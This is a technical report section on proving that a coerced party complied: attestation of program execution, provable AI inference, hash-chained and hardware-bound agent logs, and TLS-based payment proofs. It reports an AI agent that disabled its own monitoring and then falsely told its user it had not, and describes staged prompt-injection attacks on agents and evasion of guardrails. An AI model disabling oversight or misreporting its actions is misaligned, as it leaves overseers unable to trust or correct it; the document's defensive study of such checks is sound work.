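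An earlier design, SMART, measured the code and then jumped to its first instruction. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues argue that this guarantees only that the code starts. Malware could interrupt the program and never resume it, the device could lose power, or direct memory access could change the output. A proof must be made after the run to cover these events, because only then can it include the output and a record of how the run went. Measuring after the run is not enough by itself, since without EXEC the target could still swap programs between the run and the measurement.

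The formal definition of security is a game in which the attacker controls the device's software and wins if the verifier accepts a proof when no complete run took place between request and response, or when the run produced a different output. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches every state a design can reach, to confirm that their hardware obeys ten rules about EXEC. They then used a computer-aided proof to show that under these rules EXEC can be 1 during XProve only after a complete, undisturbed run. They also proved that forging H would require breaking VRASED, the underlying attestation scheme, which relies on HMAC.

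The APEX prototype uses an open-source version of the MSP430, a Texas Instruments microcontroller. APEX needed about 2 percent more registers and 12 percent more look-up tables, the basic logic units of a programmable chip, than VRASED alone. Together, the two added 44 registers and 302 look-up tables to the unmodified microcontroller, increases of about 6 and 16 percent. Programs ran at their normal speed, and computing a proof over 8 kilobytes of memory took about 0.9 seconds. The team also built a demonstration fire sensor that could prove it had taken its temperature and humidity readings.

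APEX's main weakness in compellence is that its threat model excludes physical attacks, while the target usually owns the device. HMAC also requires the verifier to have the device's secret key, so the demander would have to get it from the manufacturer or the target. A target that knows the key can compute any H it likes. Digital signatures would avoid sharing the key, but a shared key does spare the target from leaving lasting proof that it gave in, since the demander could have computed H itself.

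### Checking the path the program took

A proof of execution does not rule out bugs in the program. *Tiny-CFA* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik, 2020) gives the example of a medical syringe pump whose software checks that the dose is below ten units before injecting it. Another function copies incoming commands into a space with room for five. A sixth command overwrites the address the processor returns to when the function ends. An attacker can set that address to the line just after the safety check, so the pump injects an overdose. The run would pass both ordinary attestation and APEX, because the code is unmodified and the processor never leaves ER.

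Control-flow attestation detects such attacks by recording the path a program takes through its instructions. *C-FLAT* (2016) introduced it. Each time the program jumps, branches or returns, a protected part of the processor adds the step to a running hash, much as a TPM extends a register. The verifier compares the final hash with the hashes of all valid paths.

A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches in a row has 2³⁰ valid paths, more than a billion, and a loop that can repeat any number of times adds more. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) notes that even when the verifier can tell that a hash is invalid, it cannot determine which path the program took or how the attacker diverted it. Most newer schemes therefore send the full list of jumps. In *ENOLA* (2025), for example, the verifier steps through the program and checks whether each recorded destination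 is allowed at that point. The verifier no longer has to list every path in advance, but the device has to store and send a log that grows with the length of the run.

Tiny-CFA produces such a log without hardware beyond APEX. A tool modifies the program to write each jump to the output region and adds checks that stop the program from overwriting earlier entries. In tests on a syringe pump, a fire sensor and a distance sensor, the logs took up 30 to 2,068 bytes, and the programs ran about 2 to 50 percent slower. C-FLAT had slowed the syringe pump program by about 76 percent.

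Other designs limit or extend what the device records. According to *SpecCFA* (2024), ARI logs only the jumps into, out of and within parts of the program that the user marks as critical. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested *ARI* on five cyber-physical platforms, in which software controls physical equipment. An attacker can also corrupt a value, such as the dose, without changing the path, so *OAT* (2018) checks critical data as well as jumps. This reportedly adds 2.7 percent to running time. *ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counters both kinds of attack on the autopilots of robotic vehicles without breaking their real-time limits.

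If the demander supplies both the program and the data, and the program is deterministic, there is only one valid execution path. But the demander has to run the program to find that path, which also gives them the output. Control-flow attestation is therefore more useful when some of the input comes from the target or its surroundings, because that input could trigger a bug.

### From microcontrollers to AI servers

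APEX's ban on interrupts is inconvenient even for a syringe pump, which may need a timer interrupt to stop it. *ASAP* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2022) relaxes the ban by putting the code that handles approved interrupts inside the executable region, so that only other interrupts reset EXEC. A server running a large AI model is much harder to cover because it handles interrupts constantly, runs many programs at once and leaves most of the arithmetic to GPUs. A 2024 overview by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues lists extending these guarantees to more powerful devices as a topic for future research.

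Servers can get a similar result from trusted execution environments, which tolerate interruptions because outside software can't alter the protected memory. They have no EXEC bit, so the program has to include a hash of its output in the quote as its last step. If the demander has checked that the code can reach this step only by finishing the job, the quote is evidence of a completed run, provided no bug lets the program skip ahead.

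*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies this approach to language models. One attestation identifies the model and another commits to each input. A final signature, described as a proof of inference, covers a hash of the instructions, both earlier attestations and the output. If the target swaps the model or changes an input, the final signature fails verification. This is close to what the first sample demand requires, provided the demander trusts the hardware and the software that signs.

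*Attestable Audits* (2025) ran safety tests on AI models inside a trusted execution environment, so that a developer could prove which model had produced a given score. Its prototype ran on Amazon's hardware using CPUs alone, so it was slow and expensive and required a compressed version of the model. The paper estimated that a production version on suitable GPUs might reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

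Another option is to leave the GPU outside the trusted boundary and check its results. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and checking a product takes much less computation than producing it. If the GPU returns C as the product of A and B, the trusted program picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, while standard matrix multiplication takes about 69 billion. With exact arithmetic, a wrong C is very unlikely to pass. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) focuses on attention, the step in which a model relates each word to earlier ones, and reduces the traffic between the GPU and the trusted processor.

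Few commercial AI services offer such evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon sell confidential computing, but not through Vertex AI and Bedrock, their main services for running AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any confidential inference. According to the paper, providers could adapt existing infrastructure if a regulator gave them two or three years. For now, a target that has to prove what a model produced would usually need to run an open model on its own confidential virtual machine.

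### Cryptographic proofs of computation

A target can also prove an output mathematically, without trusted hardware. It runs the program, records every intermediate value and commits to that record with a hash. The program's rules become equations that the recorded values must satisfy. Checking every equation would take as long as rerunning the program, so the two sides use a shortcut.

One widely used shortcut is the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the target claims that a polynomial g, summed over every combination of zeros and ones for its n variables, gives the total T:

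T = Σ g(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The sum has 2ⁿ terms. In the first round the target leaves x₁ free, sums over the other variables and sends the resulting one-variable polynomial g₁. The demander checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = T, then picks a random number r₁. The target must then show that g₁(r₁) is the correct sum over the remaining variables, which is the same kind of claim with one fewer variable. After n rounds the demander needs only one value of g, which they can check using the target's commitment.

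If T is false, the target has to send a false polynomial to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a random r₁ reveals the false one unless r₁ is one of those points. If the random numbers are drawn from a set of size |F|, the target's chance of escaping detection in a given round is at most d/|F|. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) puts the error in any one round at 2⁻¹⁰³ for a full system built on this protocol. In practice, the target derives the random numbers by hashing its earlier messages, so it can produce the whole proof without the demander taking part.

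Proving an inference has quickly become faster but is still slow. An older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). By Solberg's comparison, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token (a word or part of one). Anthropic published a system called FlashProve in November 2026.

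| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Hides the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | About 18.8 MB | Yes |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers. For FlashProve, Song (2026) gives a factor of 71 to 93 in *FlashProve-Next*, measured against the time an ordinary server needs to process the same prompt. Pogorelec (2026) gives 70 to 95 in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving a billion-token job would cost about $15,600 if the target could split it into requests of that size.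 That may be small next to the harm threatened, but it would be too much for routine use.

The proofs also cover a modified model. Ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the batch, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses exact integer arithmetic. On one standard text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. A demander can accept this by naming the integer version in the demand, but the target can't use the proof for text that an ordinary server has already produced. A FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, whereas a Sable proof covers the whole reply.

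Song proposes checking random samples of the original floating-point computation instead. At the default setting, a target could falsify just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 percent multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Proving a run of a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, so this method is not yet a low-compute alternative for large models.

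For the first sample demand, a full cryptographic proof is stronger evidence than a quote, if the target can practically produce one. Owning the machine doesn't help the target forge a proof, and the demander doesn't need to trust a chip maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with requirements to pace AI development. The proofs could show that a declared computation was genuine, but they wouldn't reveal any computations the developer left undeclared.

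## What does a signed log of an AI agent's actions add?

A proof of execution covers one program and one output. An AI agent working on a demand to delete a dataset may take dozens of steps, such as searching folders, calling tools and deciding when it has finished. The target can offer the demander a signed log of those steps. The log holds information that a quote lacks, including who authorised each action, what the agent asked a tool to do and what the tool returned. Whether the demander should believe the log depends on who wrote the entries and whether the agent could act without being logged.

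### How a hash-chained log works

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which each entry is a short text record with twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action and its outcome. Another field holds the hash of the whole previous entry and is empty in the first entry of a session. Entries can also carry an optional digital signature.

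If dᵢ is the data in entry i, the hash of that entry is

hᵢ = H(dᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

A TPM extends a register in much the same way. But a TPM keeps the latest value in a chip, where software can't overwrite it, while an agent's log usually sits in an ordinary file.

Suppose that the demander has ordered the target to delete a stolen customer file, and the target's agent writes four entries:

1. Session opened.
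2. Agent opened the customer file.
3. Agent copied the file to a second disk.
4. Agent deleted the customer file.

If the target removes entry 3 to hide the copy, entry 4 still contains h₃, which no longer matches the entry before it. The target can replace h₃ with h₂, but that changes the hash of entry 4. In a longer log, it would then have to rewrite every later entry.

Rewriting them takes a computer almost no time. Signatures would stop an outsider from doing this, but the target has the signing key. The demander can detect the change only if they, or someone they trust, already hold the original h₄. They could ask for the latest hash every hour. Each hash depends on all the earlier entries, so the target could rewrite at most the last hour of the log without being caught.

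| What the target does | Does the chain reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Changes or removes an old entry and leaves the rest alone | Yes |
| Rewrites and re-signs every later entry too | Only if the demander holds one of the original hashes |
| Drops the newest entries | Only if the demander holds the hash of a dropped entry |
| Never records an action | No |
| Acts through a second agent that keeps no log | No |

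Sharif's format lets the target keep some of the log's content private. Entries can hold hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs instead of the text, so the demander can check the text only if the target provides it. To comply with privacy law, the target can also replace an entry's content with a "tombstone" that leaves the chain intact. A demander who finds a tombstone at the time of the deletion can tell that something happened then, but not what it was.

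### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if every relevant action has an entry. Hash chains and signatures are evidence only of integrity. In the example, a runtime that never wrote the third entry would still have produced a valid chain of three entries.

How much the log's completeness matters depends on the demand. One true entry may be enough to show that the agent ran a program or sent a payment order. To verify deletion, the demander needs a true entry for the erasure and also needs to know that the log isn't missing an entry for a copy. If the demand is to stop scanning a network, the only evidence is the absence of scan entries, which would also be absent if somebody had switched the recorder off.

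The timing of entries can help a little. Sharif's format requires each entry to state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. An entry written beforehand can show that a check allowed or refused the action but not how the action turned out, while one written afterwards can report the result but not that any check came first. For AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the format requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent. If the agent then crashes halfway, the log has an entry from before the action but none reporting its result, and the demander can ask what happened.

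A dishonest recorder can still backdate an entry. Sharif recommends outside timestamps for agents with the strongest identity checks. Such a timestamp shows that an entry existed by a certain time, and a nonce from the demander would show that the entry was written after the demander sent it, but neither shows when the action took place.

### Why the agent's own signature is self-report

An agent typically combines a language model with a runtime, the ordinary software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. The model's account of what it did is poor evidence. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that removed a monitoring tool and then falsely told the user that it had not. A runtime's log is better evidence because it can list the tool calls the model made, regardless of what the model later writes about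 them.

But the target also controls the runtime. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, examines a signed, append-only record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was, which he calls an *action evidence package*. If the operator secretly swaps the model or disables a safety filter, the runtime can still produce a well-formed record with a valid signature. The signature shows that someone used the runtime's key, but it doesn't identify the software that was running.

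Sokolov compares the package to a logbook that an aircraft's own crew writes. Investigators trust a flight recorder more because its manufacturer seals it and someone other than the airline opens it. In *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, Emirdag (2026) similarly objects to operators' own logs because operators can change them and no third party vouches for them.

A self-signed log still has some value because it commits the target to one detailed account, which a demander who keeps a copy can compare with later evidence. If the customer file appears for sale in a month, a signed log with no entry for copying it is evidence that the target lied or lost control of its agent. That may deter a target from lying if it expects to deal with the same demander again. The log does little to help a demander who has to decide before such evidence appears.

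### Binding the record to a TPM quote

Sokolov's remedy ties each record to hardware evidence about the machine that produced it. The machine hashes the outcome in the record together with a fresh nonce, and the TPM includes the result in a signed quote. The quote also covers the TPM's registers, one of which holds a measurement of the AI model.

Sokolov tested this on one developer's computer with a TPM emulated in software and an invented action record. He extended registers 0 to 3 to simulate a measured boot, using register 3 for the model. A small checking program verified the quote's signature and nonce and compared the registers with known good values. Sokolov ran four cases:

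| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct registers and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different value in the model's register | Contested |
| The first case's quote, sent again in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| A false outcome presented with the first case's quote | Rejected |

The second case is the most useful to the party demanding the action. The action record had no faults and showed a properly authorised action, but the attestation quote showed that the machine was not in the state its operator claimed.

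The experiment shows that the parts work together, which is all Sokolov claims. It used an emulated TPM, which protects its keys no better than any other program does. Register 3 held a placeholder instead of the hash of a real model, and many operators do not measure their models at all. The checking program did not examine the manufacturer's certificates. Sokolov's scheme gives each action one of three verdicts on authorisation and one of three on the platform, and the experiment produced three of the nine possible combinations.

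In the fourth case, Sokolov substituted the false outcome after the TPM had signed the true one, but a target that writes a false outcome before requesting a quote would pass. On an ordinary computer, any program with permission to use the attestation key can request a quote, so the demander has to know that only the approved runtime can use the key and that it records outcomes accurately.

With that settled, the target could put the latest hash of the log in the quote instead of a single outcome. One quote would then commit the target to every entry up to that point, but it would not show that the runtime had recorded everything.

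### Putting the recorder in the agent's path

The target can make a log more complete by placing the recorder where the agent can't bypass it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with this structure, built for a different purpose. A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls and replies against safety rules. Users of an online agent can't see whether its developer runs the advertised guardrail, and the developer may not want to reveal how the agent works.

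Their system puts the guardrail and the agent inside an AWS Nitro enclave. A public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail, starts first, and the hardware measures it. The wrapper then loads the private agent, which the hardware doesn't measure. The agent can reach a language model only through a proxy inside the enclave, and the proxy applies the guardrail to everything that passes. For each reply r to an input x, the enclave obtains a signed attestation containing the wrapper's measurement and

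d = Hash(x, r)

A user checks that the measurement matches the published wrapper and that d matches the conversation.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as its language model. They simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times and the reply 100 times. They detected every change. These results confirm that the software checks what it should, but they don't measure resistance to a skilled attacker, since any working hash and signature scheme would catch such changes.

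Latency rose by 34 percent on average, and by 25 to 38 percent on individual tasks. Producing an attestation added about a tenth of a second, and checking one took five milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary server that would otherwise have been enough, mainly because the enclave has to hold its whole operating system and software in memory. That increase is steep for a free chatbot, but a target trying to avoid a threatened harm would pay less than $5 a day for the server.

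The guardrail itself performed much less well. On a set of real conversations, Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, found 54 percent of the unsafe content, and 59 percent of what it flagged was unsafe. The attestation would have been just as valid for the unsafe messages the filter missed. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and build an agent that gets past it.

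A demander could ask for the same arrangement with a recorder in place of the guardrail. The measured wrapper would log every tool call before passing it on, so the log would include everything the agent did through the wrapper. Recording is also simpler than guarding, since it only requires copying each request, not evaluating it.

Several of the system's weaknesses would remain. If the unmeasured agent can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, it may bypass the wrapper, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only prompts that cannot execute. The guardrail's model ran on an outside company's servers, so the attestation could cover the code that called the model but not the model itself. In the version they deployed on the messaging service Telegram, the signed data included the agent's reply but not the user's question. A target could therefore present an honest "yes,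 done" from that version as the answer to a different question. The demander should insist that the signed data include the request and a nonce.

### Checking an agent's system calls

The operating system can also log an agent's actions. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A recorder in the kernel can log these calls without relying on reports from the agent or its runtime.

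*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, AEGIS, built for the shared computing clusters that scientists use. It is meant to counter prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. A hijacked agent still has its user's passwords and permissions, so ordinary access controls don't stop it.

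AEGIS starts with a profile of what the agent may do for its task, such as which folders it can read, which addresses it can contact, which tools it can run and how much data it can send. A probe in each machine's kernel monitors six kinds of system call. A collector signs a bundle of the activity the probe has recorded every second and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also sends random challenges so that a machine can't delay its reports, and it records its decisions in a hash-chained log. If AEGIS finds a violation, it can slow the job, cut off its access to files, suspend it or end it.

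Li and colleagues staged four attacks. In the first three, the malicious instructions came from a poisoned file in shared storage, text planted in a temporary folder and a compromised tool. In the fourth, two hijacked agents worked together, one leaving data in a shared folder and the other sending it out. With constraints alone, AEGIS detected three of the four attacks. It detected all four once the team added "signatures", which here are known patterns of malicious instructions, not cryptographic signatures.

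Four scripted attacks are too few to give a meaningful detection rate. The 75 percent rate also depended on specialised checks, including limits on data volume and a search for files that one agent writes and another soon reads. A minimal policy that checked only file paths detected none of the attacks. In separate tests on a working cluster machine, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, typically after half a second, by which time 50 to 519 bytes had left. It raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions.

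The design suits a demand to stop better than an ordinary log does. A profile could forbid all connections outside the target's own network, and the bundles would then provide evidence covering every second of the agreed period. Because bundles arrive even when nothing happens, a gap would show that the recorder had stopped. But bundles cover only what the probe monitors. Linux programs can send data with calls outside the six, and any action the profile fails to forbid does not count as a violation.

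AEGIS also assumes that the checker controls the cluster. Li and colleagues trust the kernel, the collector on each machine and the job scheduler, and they assume that the attacker starts without administrator powers. A demander usually controls none of these components, while the target is the administrator. The target could alter the kernel so that the probe misses forbidden connections, and the collector would then sign bundles that show no forbidden connections.

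The two sides could move the kernel and the probe inside a confidential virtual machine that allows no logins, so that attestation would reveal any change to the recorder. Li and colleagues did not build this. It would also provide evidence only about that virtual machine, and the target could keep scanning from another one.

### Re-running a logged action

For most programs, the demander can check a log by rerunning the program on the recorded input and comparing the outputs. This is less reliable for a language model, because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. It computes a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) draws the general conclusion that verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

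Even a little randomness can make two honest runs of a model unlikely to produce the same reply. Suppose that at each of 50 points in a reply the model has a 90 percent chance of choosing one word and a 10 percent chance of choosing another. Two honest runs agree at any one point with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and at all 50 with probability 0.82⁵⁰, or about 1 in 20,000. A mismatch is therefore almost no evidence that the log is false, though a match over a long reply would be strong evidence that it is true.

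Sokolov points out that this randomness does not break the link between a record and a quote. The quote still shows that the machine presented this outcome while it was in this state. But the demander can no longer derive the outcome independently. To make that possible, the log would have to include the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator when the model began to write.

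Both runs would also need the same numerical set-up, because rounding depends on the order of the arithmetic. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs add numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, after which every later word may differ too.

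The demander should also supply the random seed and fix the input. Otherwise the target could try thousands of seeds and log only the run with the most convenient reply.

If exact repetition is impractical, a demander with a copy of the model can feed it the logged reply and calculate how probable each word was. A long reply full of very improbable words suggests that a person or a different model wrote it, or that the model was given a different input. The test would not catch a target that had generated many replies and kept the most convenient one.

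Actions that involve tools are harder to check by re-running the model, because repeating a payment would send the money twice and a web page may have changed. The demander therefore has to give the model the tool responses recorded in the log, which the target could have invented. A successful re-run shows that the model would have requested the action given those responses, but not that anyone carried it out.

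### Standards for agent records at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the standard attestation architecture, has no finished standard for AI agents' records, but its general standard for signed statements could cover them. The IETF published that standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), in June 2026. Under it, someone signs a statement and registers it with a transparency service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt.

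The service can hold the original hashes for a demander. Once the service has issued a receipt for a record, the target can't deny that the record exists, rewrite it or show different histories to different people. The target can register a hash and keep the record itself private, although the registration still reveals that something happened at that time. That could matter to a target that wants to comply quietly. The system doesn't require the target to register every action.

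In late November 2026, the document list for the IETF's working group on the subject, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, included more than a dozen drafts proposing ways to apply this to agents. They cover records of agents' actions, refusals, permissions and reasoning. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), for example, defines a signed format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning traces. All are individual submissions that the group has not adopted. Sharif's format is also an individual draft. An Internet-Draft lapses after six months unless its authors renew it.

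An attempt to start a dedicated working group has so far failed. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session to form a group that would have defined common records linking a user's intent, the permissions an agent passes on and the resulting actions. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

In September, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) published a revised draft of *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight, and the request passes through the user's own agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that they can't cancel. To find out which agent was at fault, an auditor needs records from all three, linked by a shared identifier. The draft therefore has each party record its own part, including the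 outside services that carry out the agents' requests.

Some proposals for signed agent logs combine attestation, used to check whether a record is authentic, with transparency logs, used to check whether it existed as claimed. They also separate the record store from the agent, because an agent that records its own actions cannot on its own give a third party a record that the agent can't later deny. If one party runs both the agent and the record store, they call for an independent recorder or registration with a transparency service.

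Kühlewind and Birkholz list cases that their architecture does not solve, including a service that refuses to record what happened and collusion among the operators of every role. A target that runs the agent, the recorder and the record store is in nearly the same position as those colluding operators, and it needs no one else's cooperation.

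## Can an action outside the machine be proved?

The target can run a program using only its own machine, but to pay a sum, the second sample demand, it also needs a bank to act. Suppose the demander orders the target to pay $10,000 into a hospital's account by Friday. The target replies with a fresh quote from an enclave running an approved payment program, and the quote's data field holds a hash of the payment order. Like other proofs of execution, the quote can show that the program finished, but the hospital may still have received nothing.

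### From payment order to settled payment

A bank transfer goes through roughly seven steps:

| Step | Who controls it | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The program writes and encrypts the order | The attested program | The target's quote |
| 2. The operating system sends it | The target | A reply from the bank |
| 3. The network carries it to the bank | Network operators | A reply from the bank |
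| 4. The bank accepts it | The target's bank | The bank's confirmation |
| 5. The bank debits the target and sends the money on | The target's bank | The target's bank statement |
| 6. The hospital's bank credits the hospital | The hospital's bank | The hospital's bank statement |
| 7. Nobody can reverse the payment any longer | The banks and the payment system's rules | The end of the period for reversals |

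The trusted boundary ends after the first step. An enclave has no network connection of its own, so the program has to pass the encrypted order to the operating system, and the target can make the operating system discard it. If the order reaches the bank, the bank may still reject it for lack of funds or suspected fraud. Some kinds of payment can also be reversed weeks later, so a target could pay, wait for the demander to withdraw the threat and then take the money back.

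The program can get some information about the later steps from the bank's reply. If the program holds one end of a connection secured by Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic, the operating system can block messages but can't read them, change them or fake an answer from the bank. If the bank answers "accepted", the program can put a hash of that answer in a second quote, and the evidence then covers step 4. But an attested program still gets information about the outside world only through messages, so the demander has to trust whoever sent them.

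Attesting that an order was sent is also fragile. If the machine loses power just before the bank's answer arrives, the target has paid but can't prove it, and running the program again might make the payment twice. It is usually safer to prove what the bank's records show afterwards, since the target can check them as often as it likes.

### Receipts from the bank or the recipient

The simplest proof is a receipt, signed with the bank's key, that states the amount, both accounts, the date and a reference number chosen by the demander. The reference number stops the target from presenting a receipt for some other payment. The demander can check the receipt without attestation, because the bank's signature is valid whichever machine sent the order.

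The wording of the receipt determines which step it covers. "Order accepted" covers step 4, while "funds credited" covers step 6 and has to come from the hospital's bank or the hospital itself. The signer may also have a reason to lie. A state-owned bank might sign a false receipt for its own government, and a recipient who hopes to be paid twice might deny having received anything.

Most websites don't sign what they show their customers. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) points out that methods relying on the website's help require the website to change its software, and also let it decide which data its users can prove. A target whose bank offers no signed receipts needs another way to prove what the bank's website shows.

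### Inclusion proofs from a public blockchain

Payments in cryptocurrency leave a public record. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, adding transactions in batches called blocks. Each block has a short header, which contains a single hash covering all the block's transactions. For a block with four transactions, a, b, c and d, that hash is

root = H( H(H(a) ‖ H(b)) ‖ H(H(c) ‖ H(d)) )

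To prove that c is in the block, the target supplies c, H(d) and H(H(a) ‖ H(b)). The demander hashes c, joins the result to H(d) and hashes again, then joins that to the other supplied value and hashes once more. If the final hash equals the root in the header, c is in the block, because a false c could produce the same root only through a hash collision. The number of hashes supplied with c grows with the logarithm of the number of transactions, so a block with 4,096 transactions needs 12.

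The target could invent a whole block, so the demander must also check that the header belongs to the chain the rest of the network accepts. The newest blocks are sometimes displaced by rival ones, so a careful demander waits until several more blocks have followed. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, a block can include a transaction that failed and moved no money, so the proof must also cover the transaction's recorded outcome.

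A valid proof shows that the money reached a certain address, but not who controls that address. This matters if the demander wanted the hospital to have the money and the target supplied the hospital's supposed address.

A demander with an internet connection can look the transaction up. Inclusion proofs are more useful to a program whose connection can't be trusted, such as one in an enclave on the target's machine. But the target controls which blocks reach that program and could withhold recent ones, leaving it with an out-of-date chain.

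### Authenticated web sessions

Most payments are not on a blockchain, and the best available record is often a page on the bank's website. A screenshot of that page is easy to fake, and a recording of the TLS session is hardly better, although TLS protects the session from outsiders. When a browser connects, the bank's server signs part of the opening exchange, or handshake, to show that it is the real site. After that, the two sides authenticate their messages with keys they share. The target therefore has the same keys as the bank and can forge any reply from it, with a valid authentication tag.

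Zhang and colleagues solve this by withholding part of the key from the target until it is too late to forge anything. The target and the demander act together as a single browser. The bank picks a secret number b, the target picks t and the demander picks d. The session's shared secret is

Z = b·t·G + b·d·G

where G is a fixed, public point on an elliptic curve. The bank publishes b·G, from which the target can compute the first term and the demander the second. Neither can compute the other's. The bank receives the sum of their public values, t·G + d·G, and computes the whole of Z as it would for any customer.

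The target and the demander then use two-party computation, a method of calculating a joint result without revealing the inputs, to turn Z into session keys. In the simplest version they split only the key that makes authentication tags:

k = k_target + k_demander

The bank has k, and the target and the demander each have one share of it. The target and the demander compute the tag for the target's request together. The target sends the request, receives the bank's encrypted reply and gives the demander a copy. The demander reveals k_demander only after receiving that copy. The target can then combine the shares to get k, but it has already committed itself to the reply, and it could not have forged a tag before it had the key.

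In tests over a wide-area connection, the handshake took 2.85 seconds and the request 2.52 seconds. Proving statements about the reply took another 3 to 13 seconds. The target can reveal part of a page, or prove something about it, without showing the rest. For example, it could prove that it had paid the hospital without revealing its balance.

Revealing only part of a page makes cheating possible. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a customer named Bob has less than $1,000 but sends the bank's customer service a message containing the text "balance": $5000. He then opens his sent messages in the same session and reveals only that text. The text came from the bank's server, but it isn't his balance. A target could do the same with a sentence about a payment. To prevent this, the target must also prove where the text appears in the page's structure.

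The protocol assumes an honest server. It also works best when repeating a request does no harm, which is another reason to prove a later check of the bank statement rather than the payment order itself.

*Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), from the Ethereum Foundation's TLSNotary project, stresses that a second party must take part during the session, because no later cryptography can make up for the lack of a witness. TLSNotary's proofs convince only that witness, because an outsider can't rule out that the witness and the person proving the claim made up the session together.

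This limitation suits compellence well because the demander is the one who needs convincing. The demander can act as the witness, so it has to trust only the bank. A target that paid on Monday can log in again on Wednesday with the demander taking part. Unlike a signed quote, the record is weak proof to others that the target gave in, because the demander could have forged it by playing both roles.

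If the demander can't be online, a third party called a notary can witness the session and sign a statement about it. Anyone can check the signature later, but they have to trust the notary. Requiring signatures from several independent notaries makes collusion harder. *Collusion-Minimized TLS Attestation Protocol for Decentralized Applications* (Şen, Osmanoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design to reduce the risk of collusion when a blockchain relies on the result.

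Two other designs avoid splitting the key. In TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, the target connects to the bank through the witness's computer, which records the encrypted traffic. Afterwards, the target proves that its keys fit the recorded handshake, and the witness recalculates the tags on the bank's messages. This needs less communication between target and witness, but anyone who can divert the witness's connection to a server posing as the bank can deceive the witness. Town Crier, the earliest design to use trusted hardware, instead has an enclave conduct the session and sign the result.

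| Design | What the witness does | Whom the demander must trust, besides the website |
|---|---|---|
| DECO, or TLSNotary's default mode, with the demander as witness | Holds part of the key | Nobody |
| Proxy mode, with the demander as witness | Relays and records encrypted traffic | The network between the demander and the website |
| Either of these with a notary | The same | The notary as well |
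| Town Crier | An enclave runs the whole session | The chip's maker and the enclave's code |

If the target owns the machine that runs the enclave, the Town Crier design also depends on the chip protecting its secrets from its owner. Zhang and colleagues add that one broken enclave could leak the user's login details. But an enclave can do more with the data than methods like DECO, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds better suited to fairly simple statements, such as a person's age. In *πCreds* (2026), an enclave fetches a user's data and runs an AI model on it, with one attestation covering both steps. A demander could use this to check a vaguer demand, such as one to publish a sincere apology, though the attestation would not show that the model had judged well.

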